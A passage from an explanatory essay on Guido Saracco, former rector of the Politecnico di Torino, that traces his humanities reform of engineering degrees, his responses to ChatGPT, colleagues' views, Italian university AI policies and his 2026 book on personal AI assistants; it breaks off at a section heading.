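# Guido Saracco on ChatGPT and generative AI in universities

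## 2018 to early 2023: engineers, the humanities and the book Tecnosofia

Guido Saracco is an Italian chemical engineer and a professor at the Politecnico di Torino, Turin's public technical university, which teaches engineering, architecture and planning. He was its rector, or elected head, from March 2018 to March 2024. His successor, Stefano Corgnati, discussed the job in BioPianeta's *Università, l'importanza di energia e ambiente accanto a analisi e matematica* (2025). The Politecnico began as an engineering school in 1859 and grew quickly under Saracco. In his inaugural speech of January 2023, *Le Università come nuovi propulsori sociali* ("Universities as new social engines"), he said it had more than 39,000 students, up from 35,000 in 2017/18, and 1,290 professors and researchers, up from 950.

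Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of examples and uses them to produce text, images, sound or code on request. A text system predicts which words are likely to follow the ones so far, adds one, and repeats. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational system of this type, to the public. It could write a passable essay, solve many textbook exercises and produce working code. Universities set such tasks as homework, so they had to decide within months how to respond. When Saracco responded for the Politecnico, he already had a view of what engineers should learn, and a reform putting it into practice was under way.

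### What engineering degrees lacked

De Martin and Saracco (2022) explain the reasons for the reform most fully in *Scienze umane e sociali per l'ingegneria* ("Human and social sciences for engineering"). Their account is favourable, but they were describing their own programme, as Juan Carlos De Martin, a computer engineer, was Saracco's vice-rector for culture and communication.

De Martin and Saracco trace the problem to the history of engineering education. Modern engineering schools spread in the second half of the nineteenth century, when electricity and chemistry forced engineering to turn from a practice into a science. The leading American universities soon taught engineers a fair amount of the humanities too, partly because American secondary schools taught so little and partly because engineers would have to run large organisations. European schools felt less need to do so because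 many of their students came from the *liceo*, the academic secondary school, and already had some general culture. That suited a small elite university. In their view, it stopped being enough once the mass university replaced the elite one towards the end of the twentieth century.

De Martin and Saracco name two gaps. The first is ethical. The disasters at Bhopal in 1984 and Chernobyl in 1986 pushed some engineering schools, for instance in Sweden and the Netherlands, to pay more attention to what technology does to people. The second concerns method. In a lecture in Turin in 1996, Kenneth Keniston of MIT spoke of a crisis of "the engineers' algorithm", a rigidly reductionist and mathematical way of doing engineering. He thought it had worked for about three generations but could no longer cope with many of the main problems of the coming century without help from the human and social sciences.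 This history is plausible, but De Martin and Saracco give no figures on what Turin's own students knew.

The Politecnico di Torino had already set up an institute for advanced study in the humanities around the turn of the century, under the architectural historian Carlo Olmo. Its seminars, which included Keniston's lecture, were successful, but the institute never became established. Saracco made the humanities a main theme of his campaign for rector and wrote them into the strategic plan for 2018–2024. In autumn 2018 he appointed a working group with members from the Politecnico, the University of Turin, the Politecnico di Milano and outside academia. The group mapped what the departments already did, visited Paris and Lausanne, and ended its first phase with an international meeting on 31 May 2019, titled "Which engineer for the 21st century?"

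### The Grandi sfide course and the Theseus centre

For students, this meant a course, *Grandi sfide* ("Great challenges"), which began on 1 March 2022. The Politecnico took the idea from a course at the Swiss federal institute in Lausanne, expanded it, and made it compulsory for all students in the three-year engineering degrees. The course was worth six credits, or 60 classroom hours, and had about 3,600 students in its first round.

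In the plan De Martin and Saracco set out, all the students began with nine hours of online lectures. Telmo Pievani, a philosopher of science at Padua, recorded four of them, on subjects that included pandemics and serendipity, and the economist Jeffrey Sachs contributed one on the United Nations' development goals. The students then spent three more hours online in six groups of about 600, one for each challenge: climate, mobility, the digital world, health, energy, and technology and humanity. Each group then split into four classes of about 150. Each of the 24 classes had two teachers, one from a technical field and one from the human and social sciences, who each gave twelve hours of theory. In the last 24 hours, the students worked in groups on a specific case, using what both teachers had taught.

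For example, the computer scientist Tania Cerquitelli taught "Algorithms and democracy" with the political scientist Stefano Sacchi. Francesco Laio, head of the department of environmental engineering, taught a class on the climate crisis and cognitive bias with the psychologist Irene Ronga. Another class covered the future of work, and another covered artificial intelligence in health care. Some of Turin's engineering students could therefore discuss AI with a humanities scholar in class several months before ChatGPT was released.

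The design's strong point is that it pairs a humanist with an engineer for the same hours and on the same project, which gives the humanist a much larger role than a guest lecture on ethics would. Staff liked the idea, and well over twice as many of the Politecnico's teachers offered to take part as there were places. But *Grandi sfide* takes up only 6 of the 180 credits in an Italian three-year degree. The teachers' enthusiasm also isn't evidence of what students learned, and De Martin and Saracco report nothing on that, leaving it to a review after the first edition.

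The research side of the programme is called Theseus. The Politecnico founded this centre for the study of technology, society and humanity on 24 February 2022, after advertising four research posts that lead to permanent professorships. It hired Isabella Consolati, a historian of political thought, Alvise Mattozzi, a sociologist of technology, Vera Tripodi, a moral philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, and Roberto Lalli, a historian of science. A fifth post, in public policy, was to follow. The four joined different departments, and Theseus gives them a place to meet each other and interested engineers. De Martin and Saracco call this unique among Italian engineering schools. Five posts are few in a staff of nearly 1,300, but they are harder to undo than seminars, and the earlier institute had failed because it never took root.

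In November 2019 the Politecnico also held a public festival of technology for its 160th anniversary, with about 140 talks and some 50,000 visitors. It then turned the festival into a regular event, Biennale Tecnologia. The festival's slogan, *Tecnologia e/è Umanità*, plays on the Italian words for "and" (e) and "is" (è), so it means both "technology and humanity" and "technology is humanity". In a Politecnico statement about the Biennale, Saracco described a technical university that was increasingly opening its degrees and public events to philosophy, economics and law.

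### The inaugural speeches

A rector opens each academic year with a speech, and Saracco's speeches make it possible to put dates to his ideas. On 22 January 2020 his theme was economic. Politecnico di Torino's *“Comunità di conoscenza e innovazione” per superare l’attuale crisi sociale ed economica* (2020) records his proposal for "communities of knowledge and innovation", places where universities, firms and public bodies would work together. At the next inauguration he turned to teaching. His keywords for the training of future engineers, architects, designers and planners, in Politecnico di Torino's *Un nuovo paradigma formativo* (2020), were flexibility, multidisciplinarity, creativity and the human sciences. (That notice bears the date 24 February 2020, but it concerns the academic year 2020/21, so the year is almost certainly a slip for 2021.)

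At the opening of the 2021/22 academic year, the year *Grandi sfide* began, Saracco called for sustainable technologies whose social effects engineers work out in advance, with help from humanists. According to the Politecnico di Torino's report, he summed this up as joining creativity and rationality.

By January 2023 Saracco wanted engineering and the humanities to be more mixed. In that year's speech he spoke of technologists who are also a little humanist and humanists who are a little technologist, and listed moral philosophy, sociology, economics, law and labour policy among the subjects now in the engineering degrees. He also extended his argument about foresight beyond the university, telling the minister for universities, Anna Maria Bernini, that Italy urgently needed a foresight centre to serve the government, as several other countries already had.

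Saracco also gave a second argument for the reform in the speech. Work is changing so fast, he said, that universities will soon have to train students to invent their own jobs, which requires creativity. Traditional engineering training builds up scientific and technical knowledge but does little to develop creativity. He drew on Edward de Bono's distinction between vertical thinking, which is logical and builds models, and lateral thinking, which wanders, tolerates mistakes and transforms them. (Saracco assigned the two to the left and right halves of the brain, a popular idea that neuroscience does not support, but his proposal does not depend on it.) He proposed changing the order of teaching in part of the degree, so that students first build knowledge for themselves, then test it in groups, then work out solutions. The Politecnico was trying such methods on selected students and extending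 those that worked, including *Grandi sfide*, to everyone. It had also opened a laboratory, which Saracco called a "beauty farm" for teachers, to train its own staff in these methods.

Foresight and creativity are separate aims, though they are easy to combine in a speech. A course could make engineers more inventive without making them more careful about consequences, and an employer would probably be more willing to pay for inventiveness than for care. Saracco does not discuss what happens if the two aims conflict. He also does not mention ChatGPT in the speech, although it was about two months old by then, and he refers to artificial intelligence only as the subject of some laboratories.

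### The argument of Tecnosofia

*Tecnosofia* (Ferraris and Saracco, 2023), a 185-page book published by Laterza in spring 2023, sets out the philosophy behind the programme. Saracco wrote it with Maurizio Ferraris, a philosopher at the University of Turin. The title combines "technology" with the Greek word for wisdom, and the subtitle is "technology and humanism for a new science". *Scienza Nuova*, "new science", is also the name of a centre that the two Turin universities had run together since 2019.

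Ferraris and Saracco arrange the book's table of contents as a building. It opens with an exchange between "the technologist and the philosopher", followed by a ground floor with a lift in need of repair, nine more floors and a terrace. The lift very likely stands for social mobility, since Saracco had spoken in January of getting Italy's "social lift" moving again.

According to the publisher's summary, Ferraris and Saracco concede that technology is a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that means both poison and remedy. They still judge it favourably because humans have had the capacity for technology from the start, and because that capacity lets them preserve and multiply the value of material and cultural goods for future generations.

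Ferraris (2023) argues in *L'animale interdisciplinare* that technology belongs to human nature and is not simply something humans happen to have. In his account, an organism has only an internal purpose, which is to stay alive, while a tool has an external one, such as writing for a pen or cutting for a knife. Human beings are organisms in constant connection with tools, and with a society that assigns purposes in much the same way (the doctor is there to heal, the professor to teach). Through education they adopt these purposes as their own, which is why a human can ask what the point of something is and can become depressed when there seems to be none. A lion cannot ask this, and neither can a computer, because its program already fixes its purpose. Without technology to supplement it, he concludes, the human animal would hardly reach the life of the mind.

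Organisms evolve slowly, by natural selection. Humans progress faster because they also evolve through technology, using writing to store the past and build on it. A lion from two thousand years ago would look much like a lion today, whereas a human from that time would differ from us in dress, language and values. The chapter titles of *Tecnosofia* express the same idea in terms of capital. The lower floors cover technological, semantic, syntactic, human, ecological and epistemological capital in turn, and the seventh covers "the heritage of humanity".

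Ferraris thinks people fear the process because they tend to treat the technology before last as natural. Heidegger thought handwriting was faithful to the purity of thought and the typewriter betrayed it, but Plato had made much the same criticism of handwriting. Similarly, parents who once worried about television might now tell a child to put down the phone and watch television instead.

This justifies less optimism than it first seems to. That technology is as old as humanity shows that we cannot do without it, but its harms are as old as its benefits. A species that can store and multiply what is valuable can do the same with weapons. The optimism is conditional: in the publisher's summary, the better technology and humanism interact, the further humanity will travel along the road of progress. The upper floors of the book also support this reading. Their titles come from Marx ("from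 each according to his abilities", "to each according to his needs"), and they deal with work, education, needs and consumption, and so with who does what and who gets what. The terrace is called "technodicy", after theodicy, the attempt to justify God in the face of evil. In the article, Ferraris admits that nobody has guaranteed that humanity will win its challenges, but he thinks that trying is better than fatalism.

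The account of organisms and mechanisms is Ferraris's, and Saracco's speech of January 2023 contains nothing like it. In the speech, Saracco says that a "technological enlightenment" has sharply accelerated human life, that knowledge remains a cornerstone of social evolution, and that training must therefore mix the disciplines. One could accept this claim about education without any theory of human nature. The eighth floor of the book has a section on communities of knowledge and innovation, which Saracco had been proposing since 2020, next to a section on "Webfare", Ferraris's plan for returning to society some of the value that digital platforms draw from people's data. Both men signed the whole book, so the shared thesis is Saracco's too, but his contribution is easiest to recognise where the book discusses institutions.

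### An objection, and the question of ChatGPT

No review challenging the book's optimism can be found, but Umberto Galimberti, one of Italy's best-known philosophers, strongly holds the opposite view. His short book, summarised in Heos.it's *L'uomo nell'età della tecnica* (2024), starts from nearly the same premise as *Tecnosofia*, though it is not a reply to it. Following Arnold Gehlen, Galimberti regards humans as incomplete creatures who make up for what they lack with education, institutions, laws and politics. But he argues that these supports have given way to the demands of productivity, efficiency and success, and that technology, once a rational aid to human life, has become a self-sufficient power that reproduces itself without any purpose. Lelio Demichelis makes a related political criticism in *Carlo Galli e il controllo della tecnica* (2025). He cites the motto of the 1933 Chicago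 world's fair, that science discovers, industry applies and man conforms, and argues that people still conform in this way, now to AI, and that talk of progress hides a loss of freedom and democracy.

If Galimberti is right, the problem for Saracco is that philosophy, once inside the engineering school, will end up serving the school's purposes, rather than that engineers read too little of it. This view has some support. In the January 2023 speech, the case for new skills rests on the mismatch between graduates and jobs, the transfer of technology to firms and the revival of the economy. De Martin and Saracco also say that Pievani's lectures explained why dialogue between disciplines is "extremely useful" for solving technical problems. A humanist who is there to be useful may find it hard to say that a project should not go ahead. But permanent posts in philosophy and history give people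 some freedom to say unwelcome things, and Galimberti's view, in its strongest form, leaves nothing for anyone to do. No reply to it by Saracco can be found. The closest is Ferraris's remarks against fatalism, which are aimed at Heidegger.

Not everyone involved in the reform shared the book's mood. In an interview at the Biennale Democrazia festival, De Martin agreed that new technologies, including ChatGPT, arrive with a seductive story about how indispensable they are. The Creatori di futuro interview is titled *Chiediamoci quali sono i costi nascosti dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("Let's ask ourselves what the hidden costs of artificial intelligence are").

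ChatGPT is not one of the subjects of *Tecnosofia*, though the chapters may mention it in passing. Ferraris and Saracco could have taken notice of it, since the printer's files are dated 28 April and 3 May 2023, five months after its release. But no heading in the table of contents names ChatGPT or artificial intelligence. The closest is "Intelligence", a section of about two pages on the book's second floor, between "Information" and "Privacy".

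By 1 December 2023, the rector was explicitly linking the reform to AI. The abstract of his talk for the AI Heroes conference, *Being a Technologist in the AI era* (2023), describes the change in how the Politecnico educates technologists, which will take engineers "from nerds to creative humanists", as the university's way of meeting the challenge of AI and keeping humans in charge of decisions for as long as possible. Saracco had begun that change in 2018 for other reasons.

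## 2023 to March 2024: the rector's answer to ChatGPT

Saracco's only known statement as rector that mentions ChatGPT by name is an interview linked to a conference in December 2023. He also spoke about AI, or about the kind of teaching it was likely to disrupt, at the opening of the academic year in October, an alumni convention in November, and the December conference. He said a good deal about teachers and engineers but almost nothing about rules for students.

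### The ceremony of 16 October 2023

Five months before his term ended, Saracco opened his last academic year as rector with a kind of play about his years in office. Politecnico di Torino's *Dal Politecnico nuova linfa per il futuro* (2023) describes it as "almost theatrical". Saracco wrote the script, which had acts, music and two narrators, and played himself.

The first act was about teaching and was harsh for an inauguration. Saracco recalled graduating more than thirty years earlier with about forty job offers and no clear idea of what his job would be. He quoted a complaint in a February 1968 student magazine that every new engineer at Fiat needed two years of retraining, and said he had felt much the same twenty years later. He also described a recent graduate with top marks who returned to his supervisor's office with a small present and burst into tears because the world outside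 the university terrified him.

Saracco blamed the way universities had grown. As technology made the world more complicated, they added degrees and courses and pushed professors into narrow, "monastic" careers, until the specialists could no longer talk to each other. Student numbers rose much faster than funding, so classes got bigger. Students lost contact with their teachers and lost the discussion and group work that build critical thinking. Teaching became more about transferring information than reflecting on it.

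He did not connect this with ChatGPT, but if his diagnosis was right, ChatGPT made the problem more urgent. A lecture that mainly transfers information now competes with software that will explain the same material at any hour and at whatever level the student asks for, though not always correctly. Such software can less easily replace a discussion with a teacher who knows the student.

The figures in the same act are mixed. The number of students per teacher had fallen from 34.7 to 30.6 since 2018, which is progress but still leaves little time for discussion. A year after their master's degree, 90.7% of the Politecnico's graduates had a job, compared with 77.6% nationally. Employers were apparently less dissatisfied with the old teaching than the rector was, although having a job is weak evidence that someone has learned to think critically.

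Saracco then called up Simone Canevarolo, a third-year energy engineering student who represented students in the academic senate. Canevarolo wanted the university to value the work of student teams more, involve more students in how it was run, and do more for foreign students looking for housing. He said that passing an exam should not count as education in itself, and that listening to students in difficulty should be a basic part of teaching but was currently the exception. Many teachers, including young ones, still held to an old idea of teaching, he said. Students felt abandoned by them, and the university's counselling service could not keep up with demand.

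Saracco replied, without addressing exams, that change takes time in an institution that rightly protects its teachers' freedom, and that their careers depend mostly on research. Canevarolo asked whether that was fair in a university whose main purpose is to educate. "Honestly, no," said Saracco. He added that the Politecnico had begun to give more weight to innovation in teaching, but that the wider question was for the government and parliament.

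Saracco had written the script, so it is to his credit that he chose to put this criticism on stage in front of a government minister. The requests may well have been Canevarolo's own. But Saracco's answer also shows how little a rector can do about the problem. A rector can set up a laboratory that trains teachers, as Saracco had, but he cannot easily make a professor attend, and a professor who wants promotion has good reason to spend the time on research instead.

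### Barbara Caputo's speech

Barbara Caputo, a Politecnico professor who works on computer vision, discussed artificial intelligence in a speech in the second act. She had helped draft the government's AI strategy for 2022–2024 and co-founded an AI company, FocoosAI. Saracco introduced her as someone who could attest to the value of research across disciplines. The views in the speech are hers, and the script does not show that he shared all of them.

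Caputo began by pointing out that AI had sorted people's email and helped banks decide on loans for years, but now also created things. Students of every age had started using ChatGPT for homework, and many teachers were using it for their lessons. She said it had gained billions of users within a few months, which was far too high. She called the change "unstoppable and inevitable". Sensors now turn words, steps and purchases into data, and people produce far more of it than they can analyse, so they have to automate the analysis.

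This is a good argument for some kinds of AI, since a factory with thousands of sensors needs software to read them. It is a weaker argument for a program that writes essays, because students don't need one to handle large amounts of data. Caputo treated the two alike, as people often do when they call AI inevitable.

She criticized the industry, saying that the dominant kind of AI succeeds by using more data, processors and energy. She cited an estimate that training GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's model, used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and caused 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, about as much as 123 diesel cars produce in a year. Running the model uses additional energy. She favored "frugal" AI instead, meaning small models that work within tight limits, as they must on a drone or a satellite. She imagined industrial machines that notice when a worker comes too close and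 stop by themselves.

Caputo also wanted the state to regulate and certify AI, so that Italy's many small companies could use it with confidence. She argued that people have a right to know whether a person or a program wrote the leaflet in a box of medicine, and how far they can trust a car that helps to steer. She warned that uncontrolled AI could eliminate jobs and allow discrimination and manipulation, but she didn't want the state to give in to fear or block AI's development. She ended by telling the minister that Turin was ready to host the planned national centre for AI. The speech was therefore partly a bid for the centre, and she expected frugal AI to flourish in cars, aerospace and manufacturing, which were Turin's strengths.

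### Professors first

A month later the Politecnico's alumni met to discuss AI and human thinking. According to Politecnico di Torino's *Alumni Convention* (2023), the physicist and emeritus professor Mario Rasetti compared AI to the invention of printing and said that machines would not replace humans. Saracco closed the meeting by saying that an engineer is "a creative person par excellence", even though people think of engineers as nerds, and that the growing challenges made everything more stimulating.

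He was less relaxed at AI Heroes, a conference for developers and data engineers held at Turin's car museum on 1 December. LineaEDP's *AI Heroes* announced that his talk would introduce the day. He also gave an interview for a podcast about technology and business. The episode, A Guy with Scarf's *AI Heroes*, is undated, but its title links it to the conference and it presents him as rector.

Saracco began the interview by saying that generative AI would change many jobs very fast and would replace people in white-collar work too. He said universities therefore had to change how they prepare students, and he was working on "updating professors" with new training programmes on developments such as ChatGPT. He said "it's not going to work" if professors do not understand generative AI and "the impact on their specialization".

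Saracco's most useful point on the subject was about specialisation. A general course can teach a professor how to write a request to ChatGPT and warn that it makes things up. But only someone who knows structural engineering can work out which parts of a structural engineer's job the software now does well and which mistakes in its calculations a beginner would miss, and then decide what students still have to learn to do by hand. So the rector could not simply hand the problem to a central office.

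It also makes his plan depend on professors, the people he has least power over. In October he had admitted that research decides a professor's career and that teachers are free to teach as they like. Rethinking a course around ChatGPT takes weeks, and spending those weeks on a paper would probably help a professor's career more. Saracco did not say how many professors the training would reach or what it would contain, and he gave them no reason to attend.

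Finally, he argued that engineers should understand the social problems they are asked to solve and how technology changes society, which is why the Politecnico had hired more human and social scientists. He said that humans should direct technology towards the social good, and that to do so they need to know what the social good is. He added that the Politecnico's new engineers know this perfectly.

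Nobody knows that perfectly. Two engineers can agree on everything a face-recognition system does and still disagree about whether a city should install it. An ethics course can help them argue about that question well, and may stop them from building the system without asking it, but the course won't settle it. Saracco was speaking off the cuff in a foreign language, so we should probably be lenient about the word "perfectly". Still, his case for the humanities would have been stronger if he had said that engineers need them because the answer is so often in dispute.

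### "As long as possible"

The talk's abstract, published by AI Heroes, describes AI as a "dramatic challenge" and gives the aim of keeping humans as decision-makers "as long as possible".

The phrase "as long as possible" suggests that Saracco expected humans might one day stop making the important decisions, and saw education as a way to delay this. He did not say which decisions he meant, or what would cause humans to stop making them.

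Human control over decisions could end in two ways, and it matters which one Saracco had in mind. Machines might become better than people at certain decisions, so that keeping a human in charge would lose money or even lives. At some point, it would then be wrong to keep a human in charge. Or companies and governments might hand decisions to machines because it is cheaper, whether or not the results are good. There would then be good reason to resist permanently, through laws more than through university degrees. Training engineers helps in both cases, because someone has to judge whether a machine's recommendation makes sense. But it helps only while engineers can still understand how the machine reached that recommendation, and Saracco's phrase suggests that he knew this.

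An abstract is limited evidence, and Saracco may have meant only "as far as possible". In the interview he said that humans should direct technology, and he gave no time limit. But there he was describing what should happen, while the abstract describes what the university can hope to achieve. The two statements are compatible, and together they suggest that he was optimistic about engineers but less sure how long people would stay in charge.

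### Students, exams and bans

Saracco is not known to have said, as rector, whether universities should ban ChatGPT, whether students may use it for coursework or a thesis, or how exams should change because of it. There is no known interview with him on these questions in *La Stampa* or *la Repubblica*, though he may have talked to other newspapers. His wish to train professors doesn't show his position on these questions, because a rector can want every professor to understand ChatGPT and still want it kept out of exams. The Politecnico adopted ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, after he had left office.

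Other universities did answer these questions. Università di Siena's *L'ateneo stabilisce una policy che definisce l'utilizzo di ChatGPT*, which is undated, sets out ten guidelines. They probably come from around the time of a conference on 10 May 2023, which the university announced in *ChatGPT e modelli di intelligenza artificiale generativa nell'università* (2023). The conference programme included the rector of another technical university, the Politecnico di Bari.

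Siena's guidelines call a purely prohibitive attitude useless and counterproductive. They say teachers should get to know the software and guide students to use it critically, rather than spend their energy on policing. The university promises training for teachers and students, including videos. Anyone who uses ChatGPT in a thesis or publication must say so and specify how much. To prevent plagiarism, departments should consider oral presentations and other direct contact with students, both during courses and in exams. They should also rethink how students write and defend theses, so that examiners can see what the student contributed. Having a chatbot write the thesis remains misconduct and is subject to penalties.

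Siena and Saracco agree on training, except that he put more stress on each professor's own field and Siena included the students. Siena, unlike Saracco, also had a proposal on exams, but it was cautious. The guidelines ask departments to "begin a reflection" on assessment and do not require any of them to change an exam. Oral checks also take a lot of time. With a class of 150, the size the Politecnico used for its *Grandi sfide* course, twenty minutes per student comes to fifty hours. Saracco's complaint about overcrowded classes therefore applies here too, because teachers at a university with thirty students per teacher cannot easily talk to each student for long enough to find out what they know.

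Doing nothing can also cause harm. Giordano and Lovergine report that in January 2025 the University of Ferrara cancelled an entire exam session, including the exams of honest students, after discovering that some students had used ChatGPT to answer the questions. Sartori (2025), in *Banning, reasoning or waiting*, distinguishes the three responses of Italian universities named in the title and warns that differences in money and staff could widen the gaps between universities. Siena clearly belongs with those that reasoned, but Saracco's few statements give too little detail to place the Politecnico.

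### The forecast about jobs

Saracco's prediction that generative AI would quickly replace people in white-collar work was common at the time. In the month he left office, Orecchio (2024) collected several forecasts in *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, studiare ci salverà*. An observatory at the Politecnico di Milano expected AI to replace 3.8 million jobs in Italy within ten years. The World Economic Forum expected 14 million jobs to disappear worldwide within five years. The philosopher Mario De Caro thought that 80% of occupations would change or disappear within twenty years, and called for more welfare and lifelong training.

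These numbers are hard to reconcile. Italy has less than 1% of the world's population, yet its losses in the first forecast are more than a quarter of the world's losses in the second. Different periods and definitions may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. Saracco avoided the problem by giving no number. He also gave no deadline and named no occupation.

That makes his forecast hard to get wrong. If he means only that some office workers will lose their jobs to software, a single firm that stops hiring translators is enough to confirm it. Predicting that white-collar employment as a whole will soon shrink is much bolder, and checking that against employment figures would require knowing by how much and by when. "Change a lot of jobs" and "substitute humans" are also different predictions. An engineer who lets ChatGPT write the first draft of a report has a changed job, but may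 end up with more work if clients order more reports.

The bolder version would be awkward for the Politecnico, which trains people for this kind of work. If AI takes over the routine part of engineering, graduates will need to be good at what is left, which Saracco said was creativity and social understanding. He may be right, but he gave no evidence that employers would need as many creative engineers as they had needed ordinary ones.

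### De Martin and the hidden costs

Juan Carlos De Martin, the vice-rector who had planned the humanities programme with Saracco, had discussed ChatGPT months earlier, in the spring 2023 interview with Creatori di futuro. He described it as one of a series of "waves" he had watched arrive from Silicon Valley over 35 to 40 years. Each, he said, brought a new product with a vague and flattering name, such as "cloud computing" or "big data", and criticism came only later. He thought "artificial intelligence" was another such name and would have replaced it with something drier.

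De Martin wanted to ask at the start how AI affects workers and the environment. When a voice assistant answers correctly, he said, someone in Madagascar or Albania may have corrected its earlier mistakes, in exhausting and alienating conditions. Other workers label the data that the software learns from. The systems also use energy, and their hardware requires rare earths. De Martin did not oppose AI as such and welcomed any program that helps doctors find tumours early. But he thought ethical guidelines mostly served to delay legislation. He believed that whoever deploys these systems should be responsible for the consequences, and that the law should ban some uses outright, including autonomous lethal weapons and facial recognition in public places.

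Caputo had talked about energy too, but as a problem that better engineering could fix. De Martin treated it as one of the things to weigh before deciding whether to use the technology at all. He argued that because people make technology, they can always reverse it, and that sometimes the most useful way to use it is not to use it. This contradicts Caputo's "unstoppable" and also conflicts with Saracco's "as long as possible", since in De Martin's view people stop deciding only if they choose to. He may be too hopeful about how easily a society gives up something it relies on, but his argument is hard to fault as an answer to a university wondering whether to adopt ChatGPT, because a university can decide not to.

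De Martin held to this view and later wrote the preface to *Critica di ChatGPT* by Santangelo, Sissa and Borghi, published by elèuthera, which includes sections on the future of work and the environment. Saracco is not known to have replied to him in these years, or to have commented as rector on the workers or the energy behind ChatGPT. According to Politecnico di Torino, he said at the end of the October ceremony that the university had shared its knowledge with ordinary people to turn their fear of the future into trust. In his plan to train professors, Saracco took it for granted that the technology was coming and asked how to teach with it. De Martin would first have asked whether its benefits justified its harms, and who would bear those harms.

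## March 2024 to 2026: from ChatGPT to a personal AI for everyone

Saracco stayed at the Politecnico as a professor of chemistry after March 2024. His next known statement on generative AI is a book, *Alleati digitali. La nostra IA personale* ("Digital allies. Our personal AI"), which Laterza published in 2026. As rector he had wanted to train professors to cope with ChatGPT. In the book he imagines how people will study, work and live in about ten years, when everyone has a personal AI assistant.

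Saracco devotes part of the first chapter to universities and AI, under the heading "academic delays". The criticism also applies to him, since he ran a university for more than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

He has also turned the book into a stage monologue, much as he had turned his last inauguration into a play. He was due to perform it at OGR, a former railway works in Turin, on 24 March 2026. AI4I (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, announced it as the first in a series of public talks. Università di Padova's *Intelligenza artificiale*, the poster for a second performance in Padua on 20 May, advertised musical interludes by a choir and the question of whether AI is an "ally or rival". No account of what he said on either evening can be found.

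### What a digital ally is

Fondazione Pirelli's favourable review, *AI and humans, the alliance and its conditions*, quotes Saracco's definition of a digital ally as a device that runs generative AI. Under this definition, a person receives the device for advanced study, once the brain has developed enough in adolescence, and keeps it for life as the hardware and software improve. Saracco's "only constraint" is that the human must always keep control, evaluation and the final decision.

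The ally differs from the ChatGPT of 2022 mainly in how long it stays with one person, since ChatGPT then began each conversation without any information about the user. According to OGR Torino's *The Digital Ally. Our Personal AI* (2026), the ally would support study, work and everyday decisions. To do this well for decades, it would need a record of what its owner has learned, which jobs they have done and how they tend to make decisions. No published description of the book lists what the ally would store. Saracco evidently thought about how much information would accumulate, because one section is about what happens "when we are no longer here".

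The age limit is unusual for an enthusiast. It would leave schoolchildren without an ally, and it means Saracco accepts that AI could harm a developing brain. But the limit would not stop teenagers from using ordinary chatbots for homework, as they already do, so a nineteen-year-old would start using the ally with habits formed over years of using software that simply gives answers.

In December 2023 Saracco said humans were to decide "as long as possible", but he now says they must "always" decide. He may have become more confident, or he may only be moving from a forecast to a rule for designers. The rule is also easy to satisfy formally, since someone who approves every suggestion without reading it still makes the final decision.

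Saracco considers two places for the ally, the smartphone and a wearable device, and then discusses "first failed attempts". He probably means products such as the AI Pin, a badge with a small projector that the American company Humane sold as a phone replacement and shut down in February 2025. A wearable could see and hear what its owner does, so it could help without being asked. It would also record everyone nearby without their consent.

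The chapter on work covers the ally in companies and the professions, and as a form of welfare. In 2023 Saracco had predicted that AI would replace people in white-collar jobs. If each engineer with an ally can do the work of two, a firm may still hire half as many, even though an ally that belongs to the worker sounds less threatening than software that belongs to the employer. The worker's ownership also creates a problem, because a lawyer who changes firms would take along an assistant that knows the old firm's clients.

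### A student with an ally

Saracco bases his view of education on how the brain learns. One section is about the "four pillars of learning", a phrase that very likely comes from the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. Dehaene's pillars are attention, active engagement, feedback on errors and consolidation (practising until knowledge becomes automatic). An assistant that followed them would behave quite differently from one that simply answers questions.

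The following example is not Saracco's. Giulia, a second-year engineering student, has three weeks to prepare for a thermodynamics exam. Her ally has kept her first-year exercises, which show that she handles equations well but rarely checks whether a result makes physical sense. The ally proposes a timetable, and she changes it because she works at weekends.

One exercise concerns an insulated compressor that takes in air at 20°C and raises its pressure sixfold. A perfect compressor would heat the air to about 216°C, a rise of 196 degrees. The real one is 80% efficient, and Giulia has to find the temperature of the air leaving it. She multiplies the rise by 0.8 and gets 177°C. An ordinary chatbot would have given her the right answer, 265°C, with a neat explanation, and she would probably have accepted it and moved on. The ally withholds the answer and asks whether a worse compressor should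 heat the air more or less than a perfect one. Giulia realises that the wasted work ends up as heat in the air, so she should have divided by 0.8. Four days later the ally gives her a similar exercise without warning.

Giulia still has to make the first attempt, find the reason for her mistake and decide when she is ready for the exam. She also has to accept an assistant that withholds answers, which she may be unwilling to do the night before the exam, when another program would supply them in a second.

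Giulia's teacher could test what she has learned by asking about a turbine in an exam taken without the ally. In a turbine calculation, one multiplies by the efficiency, and a student who can explain why has understood more than a formula. The question takes no more work to mark than the ones teachers set now. The teacher could also ask to see the record of Giulia's sessions, but the record would show how long she worked rather than what she understood, and Giulia might reasonably refuse to hand it over.

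### A test in Turkish classrooms

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, compared an assistant that gives answers with one that withholds them. They ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school over four ninety-minute maths sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or software.

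The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had a tutor that used the same model, but its instructions included the correct solutions, teachers' hints and a requirement to guide pupils without giving away the answer.

During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% better than those with books alone, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% better. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% worse than the books-only group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the books-only group. Pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better than they had.

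This supports Saracco on design. How an ally is built matters a great deal, because the same model did harm in one form and no measurable harm in the other. But it doesn't support the larger promise that an ally will make people learn more, since the tutor more than doubled the pupils' scores in practice and the gain had disappeared an hour later.

The experiment has limits as a test of his idea. The pupils were younger than the age at which he would introduce an ally, and four sessions are very few compared with a lifetime of use. The model dates from 2023 and often got the maths wrong, which today's models would rarely do at this level. A better model would mislead pupils less, but it would also make copying more tempting. The damage came from letting the software do the practice, and people over eighteen do that too.

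An exam without AI tests whether Giulia can keep the control that Saracco insists on. He wants the human to evaluate and decide, and she can reject a wrong temperature only if she knows, without help, that 177°C is impossible. He therefore cannot easily object that the exam is the wrong test on the grounds that people will have AI for life and nobody tests accountants without a calculator.

### Protecting the mind, and the risks he leaves out

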